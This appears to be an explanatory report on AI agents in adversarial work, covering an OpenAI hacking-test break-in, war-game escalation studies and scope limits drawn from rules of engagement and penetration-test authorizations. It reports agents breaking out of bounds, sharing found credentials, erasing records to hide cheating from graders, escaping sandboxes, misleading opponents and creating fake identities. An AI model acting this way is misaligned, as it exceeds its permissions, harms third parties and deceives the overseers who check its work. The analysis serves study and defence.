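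OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of attempts to solve the test, so the agents apparently did not need a long-term goal to break in. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The agents left one another messages on an internal server, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. An impossible task resembles a contest against a rival too strong to beat honestly, and the chess experiments also found more cheating against such rivals.

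The tasks were graded separately, but one could still affect another. One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and posted them where agents in later tests could use them. The first agent may have had no use for the credentials after it was graded, as Barak and Edelman would expect, but they were still useful to the next agent.

About two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the scanning to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Because scanning is an ordinary part of hacking, the agents' legitimate assignment made their overreach harder to recognise.

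The agents' behavior toward their graders was a better warning sign, because a hacking assignment could explain why an agent deceives its target but not why it deceives the people who gave it the assignment. OpenAI found that the agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the automatic grader, though it found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

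### Misuse, or training for misconduct?

On one view, directed power seeking is a problem of misuse and governance. A government or a criminal chose the target, and the AI is a tool. Volt Typhoon supports this view, since the group was building footholds years before AI agents could run an intrusion. If the government or criminal had used human hackers instead, nobody would look for the cause in the hackers' psychology. On this view, the remedies are laws, treaties, oversight of intelligence services and companies that close attackers' accounts. Better values in the model help only if it can tell what it is taking part in, and the operators who deceived Claude hid that from it.

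Another view is that carrying out ordered operations trains an agent to do the same things without orders, and gives it the tools and an excuse to do so. OpenAI's investigation offers some support for the claim about training. During training, agents sometimes earned rewards after breaking into parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and such probing became more common in a training run that contributed to the research model. But these agents had not been ordered to hack. One was trying to change the time on a social media post, and another was supposed to recreate a software library. They learned to break in because they were rewarded for success however they achieved it. No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of training an agent on authorised intrusions.

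It is easier to show that such work equips an agent, because the skills needed to enter a rival's network on command would work on any network. For the test, OpenAI had also reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, according to a company statement quoted by Cyber Daily. That was reasonable, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try, but it also removed a safeguard that might have stopped the break-in.

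The part about excuses applies to both the June alarm and the cover story that worked on Claude. In each case, an intrusion passed for legitimate security work.

The evidence does not show that an agent used for hacking must become a power seeker. After the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in the same test. Behavior that changes this much with the setting is not a fixed trait. But this offers little reassurance in espionage, where the principal writes the instructions and may want the agent to use any means available.

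The first view seems right about who is responsible for ordered attacks, and the second about how hard it becomes to notice unordered ones. Someone has to be responsible for unordered attacks too. CyberScoop reports that California has sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking. An agency that deploys hacking agents would need a record of what it ordered, kept where the agents cannot alter it. Without that record, an unordered attack could look like an ordered one, and an official could blame a rogue agent for an attack he ordered.

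### When obedience is the danger

An agent that never exceeds its orders can still help someone take power illegitimately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a state. Leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and some of them refuse. If an illegal operation needs 20 people and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 12 per cent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to three, that chance rises to about 73 per cent.

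Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them rather than to the institution. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others believe to be neutral. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

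Recent cyber operations give some support to the premise about labour. In 2025, Claude did most of the work of an espionage team while a few people approved its main steps. Anthropic also found people using its models to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents, which is closer to the domestic control that a coup would require. But breaking into a ministry's computers doesn't give an attacker control of the country. Someone seizing power also needs force, money and some public acceptance, and opponents may have capable AI too. The argument is mainly about systems more powerful than those in the 2025 operation.

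Davidson and colleagues propose, among other remedies, training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. Refusal is the hardest of these to apply in intelligence work. Agencies divide secret operations into parts so that no single person knows too much, so an AI agent asked to read one official's emails may be unable to tell whether he is a foreign spy or the president's main rival.

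## How do AI systems behave in military planning and war games?

An army's planning staff works out how to defeat a rival's forces, but some of the tasks it can give to AI have a fixed standard of success. The task of calculating how much fuel a convoy needs to travel 200 kilometres is finished once the amount is correct. The question of whether a building in a drone video is an ammunition store also has a correct answer. Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, analyses drone footage to pick out potential targets.

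Other planning tasks depend on the enemy. Planners draw up several *courses of action* for a commander to compare, such as attacking from the north or waiting for reinforcements, and how good each one is depends on how the enemy would respond. A target list also depends partly on the enemy, because the most useful store to destroy is the one whose loss would hurt them most. Even the fuel calculation depends on the enemy when two armies are racing for the same bridge.

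### Why a small edge is worth so much

Suppose two armies of equally good units shoot at each other, and every unit can fire at any enemy unit. The larger an army is, the faster the other one shrinks. If the armies have $A$ and $B$ units, and each unit destroys enemy units at a rate $k$, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -kB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -kA$$

It follows that $A^2 - B^2$ stays the same throughout the battle. This is *Lanchester's square law*, which Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov worked out independently during the First World War. If 100 units fight 80 until the smaller army is gone, the number of survivors is

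$$\sqrt{100^2 - 80^2} = 60$$

The larger army starts with 20 more units than its enemy and ends with 60 more. If the battle were a series of one-to-one duels between equals, it would have only about 20 units left. The table shows what it could gain by preparing for the battle.

| What the larger army does first | Units that fight | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 against 80 | 60 |
| Brings 10 more units | 110 against 80 | 75 |
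| Keeps 10 enemy units away, for example by destroying a bridge | 100 against 70 | 71 |
| Finds the enemy divided and attacks one half at a time | 100 against 40, then 92 against 40 | 82 |

Resources, interference with the enemy and information all save units within a single battle, so a short horizon doesn't make them less valuable. They matter most when the armies are nearly equal. If 100 units fight 100, no units survive, but if 101 fight 100, the larger army has 14 left.

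Real armies retreat, hide and run out of ammunition, so the exact numbers mean little, although many US Army combat simulations still used modified versions of these equations in 2017. The law also measures only how many units survive, so it leaves out whether a general who saves 11 units by destroying a bridge has started a wider war.

### Eight nations and 27 actions

The first widely cited experiment on how language models handle such choices used models that are now old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight AI agents govern eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, an agent chose among 27 kinds of action, including sending a message, negotiating a trade agreement and launching a nuclear strike. Its instructions allowed any number of messages but at most three other actions. They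 tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times.

All five models escalated at the start, even in a neutral scenario with no initial attack, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the neutral scenario, which came to 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulation because the eight nations took so many actions. GPT-4-Base, a version not trained in safety or following instructions, chose nuclear strikes about 7 per cent of the time, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it."

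The build-up of forces is more relevant to power-seeking than the strikes are. Military capacity rose with every model in every scenario, although the agents could have disarmed, which would have improved their standing and political stability. One reason GPT-3.5 gave before an all-out nuclear attack was that a rival had acquired nuclear weapons. Arming looks like a convergent subgoal here, but Rivera and colleagues had given some nations the aim of changing the world order, so the agents had reasons to arm from the start. All the simulations lasted 14 days, so they can't show what effect a shorter or longer horizon would have.

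### Are people calmer?

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, set in 2026. The game had no nuclear options. Researchers told the models to simulate a team of human players as accurately as possible, so any difference in behaviour from the experts was also a prediction error. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed considerably with the scenario.

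Rivera and colleagues also note that people in similar war games tend to act more cautiously than the AI agents in their study did. They cite a finding from long before language models that heavily computerised war games were more likely to end in nuclear use. One explanation is that the computer models left out the costs of war that are hard to express in numbers.

People in war games are also an imperfect standard. Players know a game is meant to produce events, and they tend to act more readily than real leaders. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so there is no record of what leaders would do in the situations these experiments simulate.

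### Payne's nuclear crises

In a more elaborate experiment with newer models, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

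On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then chose one of 30 options without seeing the other's choice. Payne scored the options from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The side that chose the more aggressive option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game.

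In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a battlefield nuclear strike (450). Payne counts all of these as nuclear use, but two of the higher options are threats rather than strikes, so the number of games with an actual strike may be a little lower. No model chose any of the eight concessions, however badly it was losing. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, which includes alerts and threats, the other de-escalated on the next turn only 25 per cent of the time.

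Claude used its announcements to mislead. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched them 84 per cent of the time, which helped it build trust. Between 200 and 500 on the scale, its actions went further than its announcements 70 per cent of the time.

Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases, as the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out, came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a set of battlefield strikes in the other. The game then ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain the accident.

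### What a deadline does

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory would win. The wins in the table exclude games that models played against themselves, but the average actions include them. For comparison, a full-scale conventional assault scores 80 and the first hint of nuclear weapons scores 125.

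| Model | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

A deadline made little difference to how aggressive Claude and Gemini were, but it made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had often learned to expect restraint from it. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

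A simple calculation shows why a deadline could have this effect. Suppose a losing state has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it holds back and a 40 per cent chance if it launches a nuclear strike. Winning adds 100 points to its score, and retaliation subtracts 50. The strike adds 30 points to the state's expected winnings, which is less than the 50 it would lose to retaliation, so the state holds back. If the game ends before the retaliation, the 50 points are never subtracted, and the strike raises the state's expected score by 30.

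GPT-5.2 reasoned in much the same way in a contest over mineral deposits. When it was behind on the last turn, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It acknowledged that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but launched a limited strike and won.

However, the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. One included a warning that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation", and in another the models read that their government would be destroyed and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, but he argues that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, which suggests that the deadline mattered more than the details.

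The mineral contest gives Payne's view some support, because GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear level in both of its games even though they were about mining rights rather than survival. In earlier rounds of the "total annihilation" scenario, which Payne describes only briefly, he did not enforce the deadline and GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate. That is a fairer comparison, but running one scenario many times with only the deadline changed would settle the question. For now, it seems likely that deadlines made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, and there is little sign that they made any of the models calmer.

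### The last turn

A deadline should affect winners and losers differently, because a side that is already winning has little to gain from a desperate move. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the final round of a ten-round game whose first nine rounds were fixed in advance. The model advised the only side with nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory with no possible retaliation. The table shows how often each model launched when prompted in English, with 30 runs per figure.

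| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The nine models' average launch rate was 88 per cent when losing, 77 per cent when level and 64 per cent when winning. Opus 4.6 fits the idea of a desperate last move almost perfectly, but most of the models usually launched even when they were about to win. If a strike raises the chance of winning from 95 to 100 per cent and carries no penalty in the game, it is still the best move.

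Some models showed little restraint in this experiment, where the game left out everything that would happen afterwards. Every decision came in the final round, so the experiment can't show that the same models would have held back earlier.

Barak and Edelman argued that short tasks give an AI system little use for power that would only be useful later. These war games suggest that a short horizon can also remove the later harms, such as retaliation, that deter a state from attacking. A deployer could restore that deterrent by scoring the situation after the retaliation as well as the territory held at the deadline, but that would lengthen the system's horizon.

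### Do the games produce the escalation?

Critics have suggested that the results reflect the design of the games more than the tendencies of the models. Payne's rules gave territory to the more aggressive side and no points for saving lives, so a model trying to win had little reason to make concessions.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found some evidence for this objection. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed nations with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war both before and after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson gave that side the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

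This is the closest these experiments come to testing the effect of an order to beat a rival. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim to have found the cause. They propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with a single model to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of choosing from a list.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame models' failure to de-escalate on the texts they learn from. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to accept a defeat. Because deterrence depends on it, governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private. Panda and Reddie add that games between AI models are evidence about the models, not about how people would fight.

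Payne agrees that he is studying "machine psychology", and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He studies them because they may influence the people who make those decisions. In response to the charge that his Cold War setting invited drama, he argues that some historical background lets models use relevant knowledge, and that it cannot have dictated their choices because the three models behaved very differently with the same background. Those differences show that the setting was not the only cause, but all three models might still have been calmer in a less dramatic story.

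The lack of real stakes is harder to correct. Rivera and colleagues told the agents that their actions would have real consequences, but a model may still respond as it would in a simulation. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A model that launches in a game might therefore refuse in a realistic setting, but a deployer could get around that refusal by describing the real decision as a game.

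Wording also has a large effect. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write all its analysis in English, its launch rate in the winning position rose from 40 to 93 per cent, although the prompt was already in English. When the same prompt was used with an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent.

### Results on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Payne's tournament exactly, but other researchers have tested similar or newer models in different ways. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

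The largest test had much less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about 151 situations written by experts in international relations. It varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent.

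Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points. The country mattered more. The share was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once could easily mistake a chance result for a consistent recommendation.

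GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies with published figures, which makes it possible to compare their designs.

| Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: one question, no score and no opponent | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: up to 40 turns, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne: 12 to 20 turns, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent: final round, no retaliation, prompt in English | 100% of decisions |

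The figures are not strictly comparable, because a game contains many decisions and Payne's numbers include the most extreme threats, but counting methods alone cannot explain such large differences. The same model almost never recommended a nuclear strike as an adviser with no score to maximise, but always did in a game it could win on the last turn. The goal and scoring rule therefore seem to matter at least as much as the model's general attitude to nuclear weapons.

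None of these experiments included models released in the second half of 2026. Jensen and colleagues also did not ask human experts the same questions they asked the models. Scale AI, which helped run their study, also works on AI systems for the US military, but the researchers have published all their questions and the models' answers.

### AI in real operations

Much less is public about how AI performs in real military planning. Payne writes that armed forces already use it for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all except Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI can still influence these decisions by shaping the reports and options that reach the people in charge.

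In conventional war, the main public controversy is about using AI to choose targets. Supporters of Project Maven claim that its AI makes strikes more accurate and reduces harm to civilians. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of the early use of military AI in Somalia, found no evidence for this. The investigation also appeared as *Maven's dawn* on the website of Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. A rise in deaths after AI was introduced does not prove that AI caused it, since the number and kind of strikes may also have changed.

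Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI may propose military targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026). Suppose 20 officers have ten hours each to check targets. If software proposes 400 targets, they can spend half an hour on each. If it proposes 4,000, they have three minutes. Orders that limit the use of force may require a person to approve every strike, but an officer with three minutes can do little more than look at the evidence the software has selected.

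An army that spends half an hour checking each target may fear falling behind an enemy that spends three minutes. Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that people who rely on an AI adviser may come to carry out its proposals with minimal deliberation, which would leave the AI effectively in charge. Time pressure from a rival makes this more likely, even if the AI has no aims of its own and each of its tasks is limited to a single target.

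## Can rules of engagement and written authorization bound adversarial work?

People had ways to limit adversarial work long before AI could do it. Armies give soldiers *rules of engagement*, orders on when, against whom and how they may use force. A company that pays hackers to attack its own computers gives them a *scoped authorization*, written permission listing the allowed targets, methods and dates. Both jobs involve overcoming someone's defences, so their record is some of the best evidence on whether scope limits can hold in competitive work.

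### Hiring someone to break in

A paid attack of this kind is called a *penetration test*, and most of it would be a crime without the owner's permission. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) explains what the written permission should contain. The guide was written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government.

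1. The client lists the systems that the testers may attack, usually by network address. An "exclude list" names those they may not touch, such as a payroll database. If somebody else owns part of the network, that owner usually has to consent in writing too.
2. The document describes the permitted methods. If the testers may crack passwords, for example, it states how they will obtain them. It also states what they may not do, such as changing files.
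3. It sets the dates and hours, names the testers and identifies their computers, so that the client's staff can tell the test from a real attack.
4. It lists people to call, the events that will halt the test and who can restart it. One such event is finding a real intruder.
5. The testers log every command they run, with the time, the tool and the target.
6. The leader of the test team and a senior manager at the client sign. Lawyers may add clauses that limit the testers' liability, and testers who will enter buildings carry a signed letter to show the police.

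The testers may depart from the document only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it. When the test ends, the client closes the accounts it created for the testers, and any data no longer needed is destroyed. These last steps matter most for power seeking, because testers should not keep control of any servers after the test.

The limits make the test less realistic, since a criminal doesn't have to stop at 6 a.m. Scarfone and colleagues accept this because an unrestricted test could shut down the client's systems or expose private data.

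### Rules for using force

An army can't ask its target to sign an authorization, so its own side has to set the limits. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, explains how the United States sets them. The Secretary of Defense approves standing rules for all operations abroad and can add others for a particular region or mission. Subordinate commanders can tighten the rules, but they have to notify the secretary when they do.

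The rules allow force on two grounds, conduct and status. Force based on conduct is self-defence. A unit's commander always has the right and the duty to defend it against a *hostile act*, such as an attack, or *hostile intent*, which is a threat of imminent, though not necessarily immediate, force. The response should be strong enough to be decisive but go no further and last no longer than that requires. If there is time, the troops should give a warning first.

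Status means belonging to a force that the proper authority has declared hostile. Troops may attack members of that force without waiting for a threat, unless those members are surrendering or are too sick or wounded to fight. The hard part is then identifying who belongs to the force.

Hostile intent can be hard to recognise, so soldiers at a checkpoint may use signs, loudspeakers, barriers and warning shots to learn more about an approaching driver. Suppose one car in 1,000 carries an attacker, who ignores every warning, and an innocent driver misses each warning one time in ten. A car that drives past one warning has only about a 1 per cent chance of carrying an attacker, but after three warnings the chance rises to about 50 per cent.

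Abroad, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the decision. Commanders who need more authority send a request with reasons up the chain of command, and any level can reject it. Inside the United States, troops need the secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic that the rules do not already allow. Penetration tests also start from a list of what is allowed. Starting from such a list seems the better default for AI agents, given how readily some of them exploit whatever the rules leave out.

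Under the handbook, soldiers carry a card with the main rules but are not expected to look anything up in a crisis. They learn the rules by practising with role players, who might shout at a checkpoint guard and then escalate to shooting.

The exception for self-defence has caused trouble. According to the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), imprecise definitions have led many soldiers to see self-defence as the legal basis for using force in general. Corn's *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* also criticises the standing rules for blurring the line between defence and attack. An AI agent allowed to do whatever protects its client's network could stretch that permission in a similar way.

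### The 2009 order in Afghanistan

In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive ordering his troops to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. They could still call in a strike to defend themselves if they had no other way to deal with the threat. The first three rows of the table come from the United Nations mission in Afghanistan.

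| Deaths | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by international and Afghan government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Those killed in air strikes (included above) | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| Civilians killed by insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | 2,080 |
| American troops | 155 | about 310 | about 500 |

Over two years, civilian deaths caused by international and government forces fell by almost half, and deaths from air strikes fell by more than two thirds. The fighting was getting worse at the time, so the decline probably would not have happened without a change in how those forces fought. The directive may not explain all of the decline, because McChrystal's predecessor had issued a milder one in 2008.

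Its effect on the troops is much more controversial. Many soldiers complained that commanders refused or delayed air and artillery support. In September 2009, five Americans died as a result of an ambush in the village of Ganjgal, where troops had called for support that did not come in time. Critics blamed the directive, while a military investigation blamed negligent leadership at the command post. Gaston (2017) describes a related problem for European soldiers, whose countries tend to allow a narrower right of self-defence. One British soldier thought such limits greatly increased the risk of being killed.

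The rise in American deaths does not settle the argument. The number of American troops in the country roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, and many of them went to the most violent areas. Restraint may also have prevented some attacks. Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro (2010) found that insurgents attacked more often in a district in the weeks after international forces killed civilians there.

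General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, kept the main limits but stopped lower commanders from adding their own without his approval. This suggests that some of the complaints were about officers who applied the directive more strictly than it was written.

The directive shows that an order can reduce harm to third parties even when the people under fire would prefer more freedom. It did so because the general had a longer horizon than a platoon in a firefight. He thought NATO would lose the population's support over civilian deaths, and he accepted worse odds in some battles to avoid that. A commander who cared only about the next battle would have had little reason to issue the directive.

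### A break-in at an Iowa courthouse

In September 2019, two penetration testers, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa around midnight. The state's court administration had hired their employer, Coalfire. According to the Associated Press (2019), the $75,000 contract described physical tests and named the courthouse and two other buildings, but the state said it had asked only for tests of electronic access.

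The testers set off an alarm and stayed in the building until the police came. De Mercurio and Wynn's *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says that six officers checked the testers' permission and told them they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived and took them to jail. OODA Loop, a security news site, reports that a state official told the sheriff to release them. He refused because the building belonged to the county's taxpayers, and in his view the state had no authority to permit a break-in there.

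The testers had a signed letter, but it did not settle who could give permission. KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* reports that two former federal prosecutors investigated and found it unclear whether state officials could grant after-hours access to a county courthouse. No lawyer for the courts had reviewed the contract, and nobody had weighed the risk of not telling the local police. In October, the Associated Press (2019) reported that the contract's wording was ambiguous but that the investigators found no deception on either side.

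De Mercurio and Wynn describe a very different encounter at the state's judicial building, where a state trooper came across them, checked their permission and let them carry on. The organisation that had signed the contract was testing its own premises there, and the trooper worked for the same state.

The Iowa testers say they faced up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors dropped all the charges in early 2020 (Security Today (2020), *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared*). In January 2026, the county and the sheriff agreed to pay the testers $600,000, according to a press release from the testers' side (Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*).

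Iowa's chief justice responded by requiring a lawyer to review future contracts and giving sheriffs a say in them. These changes address the failure. Eleven years earlier, Scarfone and colleagues had recommended getting written consent from other owners. But the chief justice also banned break-ins and after-hours entry at courthouses, so testers can no longer check the buildings when a burglar would probably break in.

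### What holds the limits in place

Soldiers and testers sometimes exceed their orders, but four things help to keep them within limits. AI agents have only some of these.

| What helps | Penetration testers | Soldiers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority outside the contest | The client, if it owns the target | Law and senior commanders, who are not neutral | Only if a court, a regulator or the deployer provides one |
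| Training and the threat of punishment | Both | Both | Training, but no ordinary punishment |
| Records | A log of every command | Reports, and sometimes video | Detailed logs, if the agent can't alter them |
| A chance to stop and ask | Usually | Often not under fire | Yes, but a rival may not wait |

The biggest problem is probably the lack of an authority over both sides. A penetration test only imitates a contest, because the client employs the defenders and hires the attackers. It wants the attackers to find weaknesses but gains nothing if they keep control of its servers. A real rival would never sign an authorization for an attack on itself. A judge can limit both sides in a lawsuit, but in most commercial and military contests an agent's limits come mainly from the party that wants to win.

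The model's developer can supply some outside control. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic blocks penetration testing in the widely available Claude Fable 5.2. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of the same model. This keeps out some attackers, but approving an organisation does not establish that it may test a particular target. Coalfire was a legitimate firm with a genuine client, but that did not settle whether its testers could enter the courthouse.

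A human tester who might go to prison has a personal reason to read the contract carefully. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but nobody knows whether that prospect deters an AI agent, and the agent might only learn to hide what it does. The threat of punishment therefore has to fall on the deployer, who can decide what the agent can access.

Records are easier to keep for software than for a patrol, though OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to erase theirs. Asking for permission is also easy in principle, because an agent can pause without fear or embarrassment. But if it asks too often, the person answering will be as rushed as an officer with thousands of targets to check, and will be tempted to approve everything.

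A deployer can put an AI agent behind a *firewall*, a filter on network traffic that lets the agent contact only the addresses on a list. Armies can't restrict soldiers in the same way, because no rifle fires only at lawful targets.

### Three cases for an AI tester

Suppose a furniture retailer hires a security firm, which uses an AI agent to carry out the test. The retailer and the firm sign this document.

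| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Targets | The web shop and 40 servers, listed by address |
| Excluded | The payroll server |
| Methods | Scanning and known exploits, but no changes to files |
| Passwords | Only those that the retailer issues for the test |
| Dates | 1 to 5 June, 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Contact | An engineer on duty every night |
| Halt the test if | The shop slows down or the agent finds a real intruder |
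| Anything unlisted | Leave it alone and call the engineer |
| Afterwards | The retailer closes the test accounts, and the firm deletes the data |

The firm also sets up a firewall that lets the agent reach only the listed systems.

On the second night, a file on one of the listed servers mentions an unlisted server that runs very old software. A criminal would probably attack that server first. The retailer may well own the server, but it may have sold the part of the business that uses it, or the server may control the warehouse's fire doors. The agent should report the address and carry on with the listed servers. If the retailer confirms that it owns the server and wants it tested, the people who signed the document can add it in writing. Even before then, the retailer gets much of the benefit from learning that the server exists.

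A broader document covering "all the retailer's systems" would have made that call unnecessary. But the agent would have had to decide for itself who owned the server, and it might have been biased toward the answer that let it continue.

**A supplier's system.** The web shop sends orders to a delivery company through a connection that is already logged in, so the agent could use the shop to get into the delivery company's server without breaking anything. The firewall might not stop this, because the traffic would come from the shop. The retailer can't authorize it, because the server belongs to someone else. The sheriff in Iowa raised the same objection. Even if the engineer on duty says "go ahead", the agent should refuse until the delivery company has agreed in writing.

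An agent that asks its principal and obeys the answer would get this case wrong. The agent has to know whose permission counts, and it can't easily check that a message comes from the delivery company. The spies who used Claude in 2025 told it they were legitimate testers. So a person at the security firm should obtain the consent and change the agent's access.

The agent opens a settings file on a listed server and happens to find an administrator's password. It was allowed to read the file, but it may not use the password, because the retailer did not issue it for the test. The firewall should keep the agent away from the payroll server, but it wouldn't stop the agent from logging in to the other listed servers as the administrator, and those logins would look ordinary in the servers' records.

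The agent should note where the file is, leave the password out of its notes and call the engineer. The retailer might then approve a single login to see how far an intruder could get. Afterwards, the administrator should change the password, which protects the retailer even if the agent has kept a copy. In the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent instead shared the credentials it had found.

### Have AI agents stayed within their permissions?

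Newer models seem to respect boundaries better, at least in tests. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate a model from everything else. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

That is a large improvement, but an agent may get many such opportunities. If the chance of a violation were 3.1 per cent each time, the chance of at least one violation in 50 opportunities would be about four in five. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The experiments measured whether the models stayed inside a boundary, and apparently did not involve a rival.

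Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that during a July evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Submitting malicious code is adversarial, but it does not mean the model was competing against anyone.

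The clearest example from ordinary work is an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that it was working on a health research task. The task was not competitive, since health research does not require anyone else to lose.

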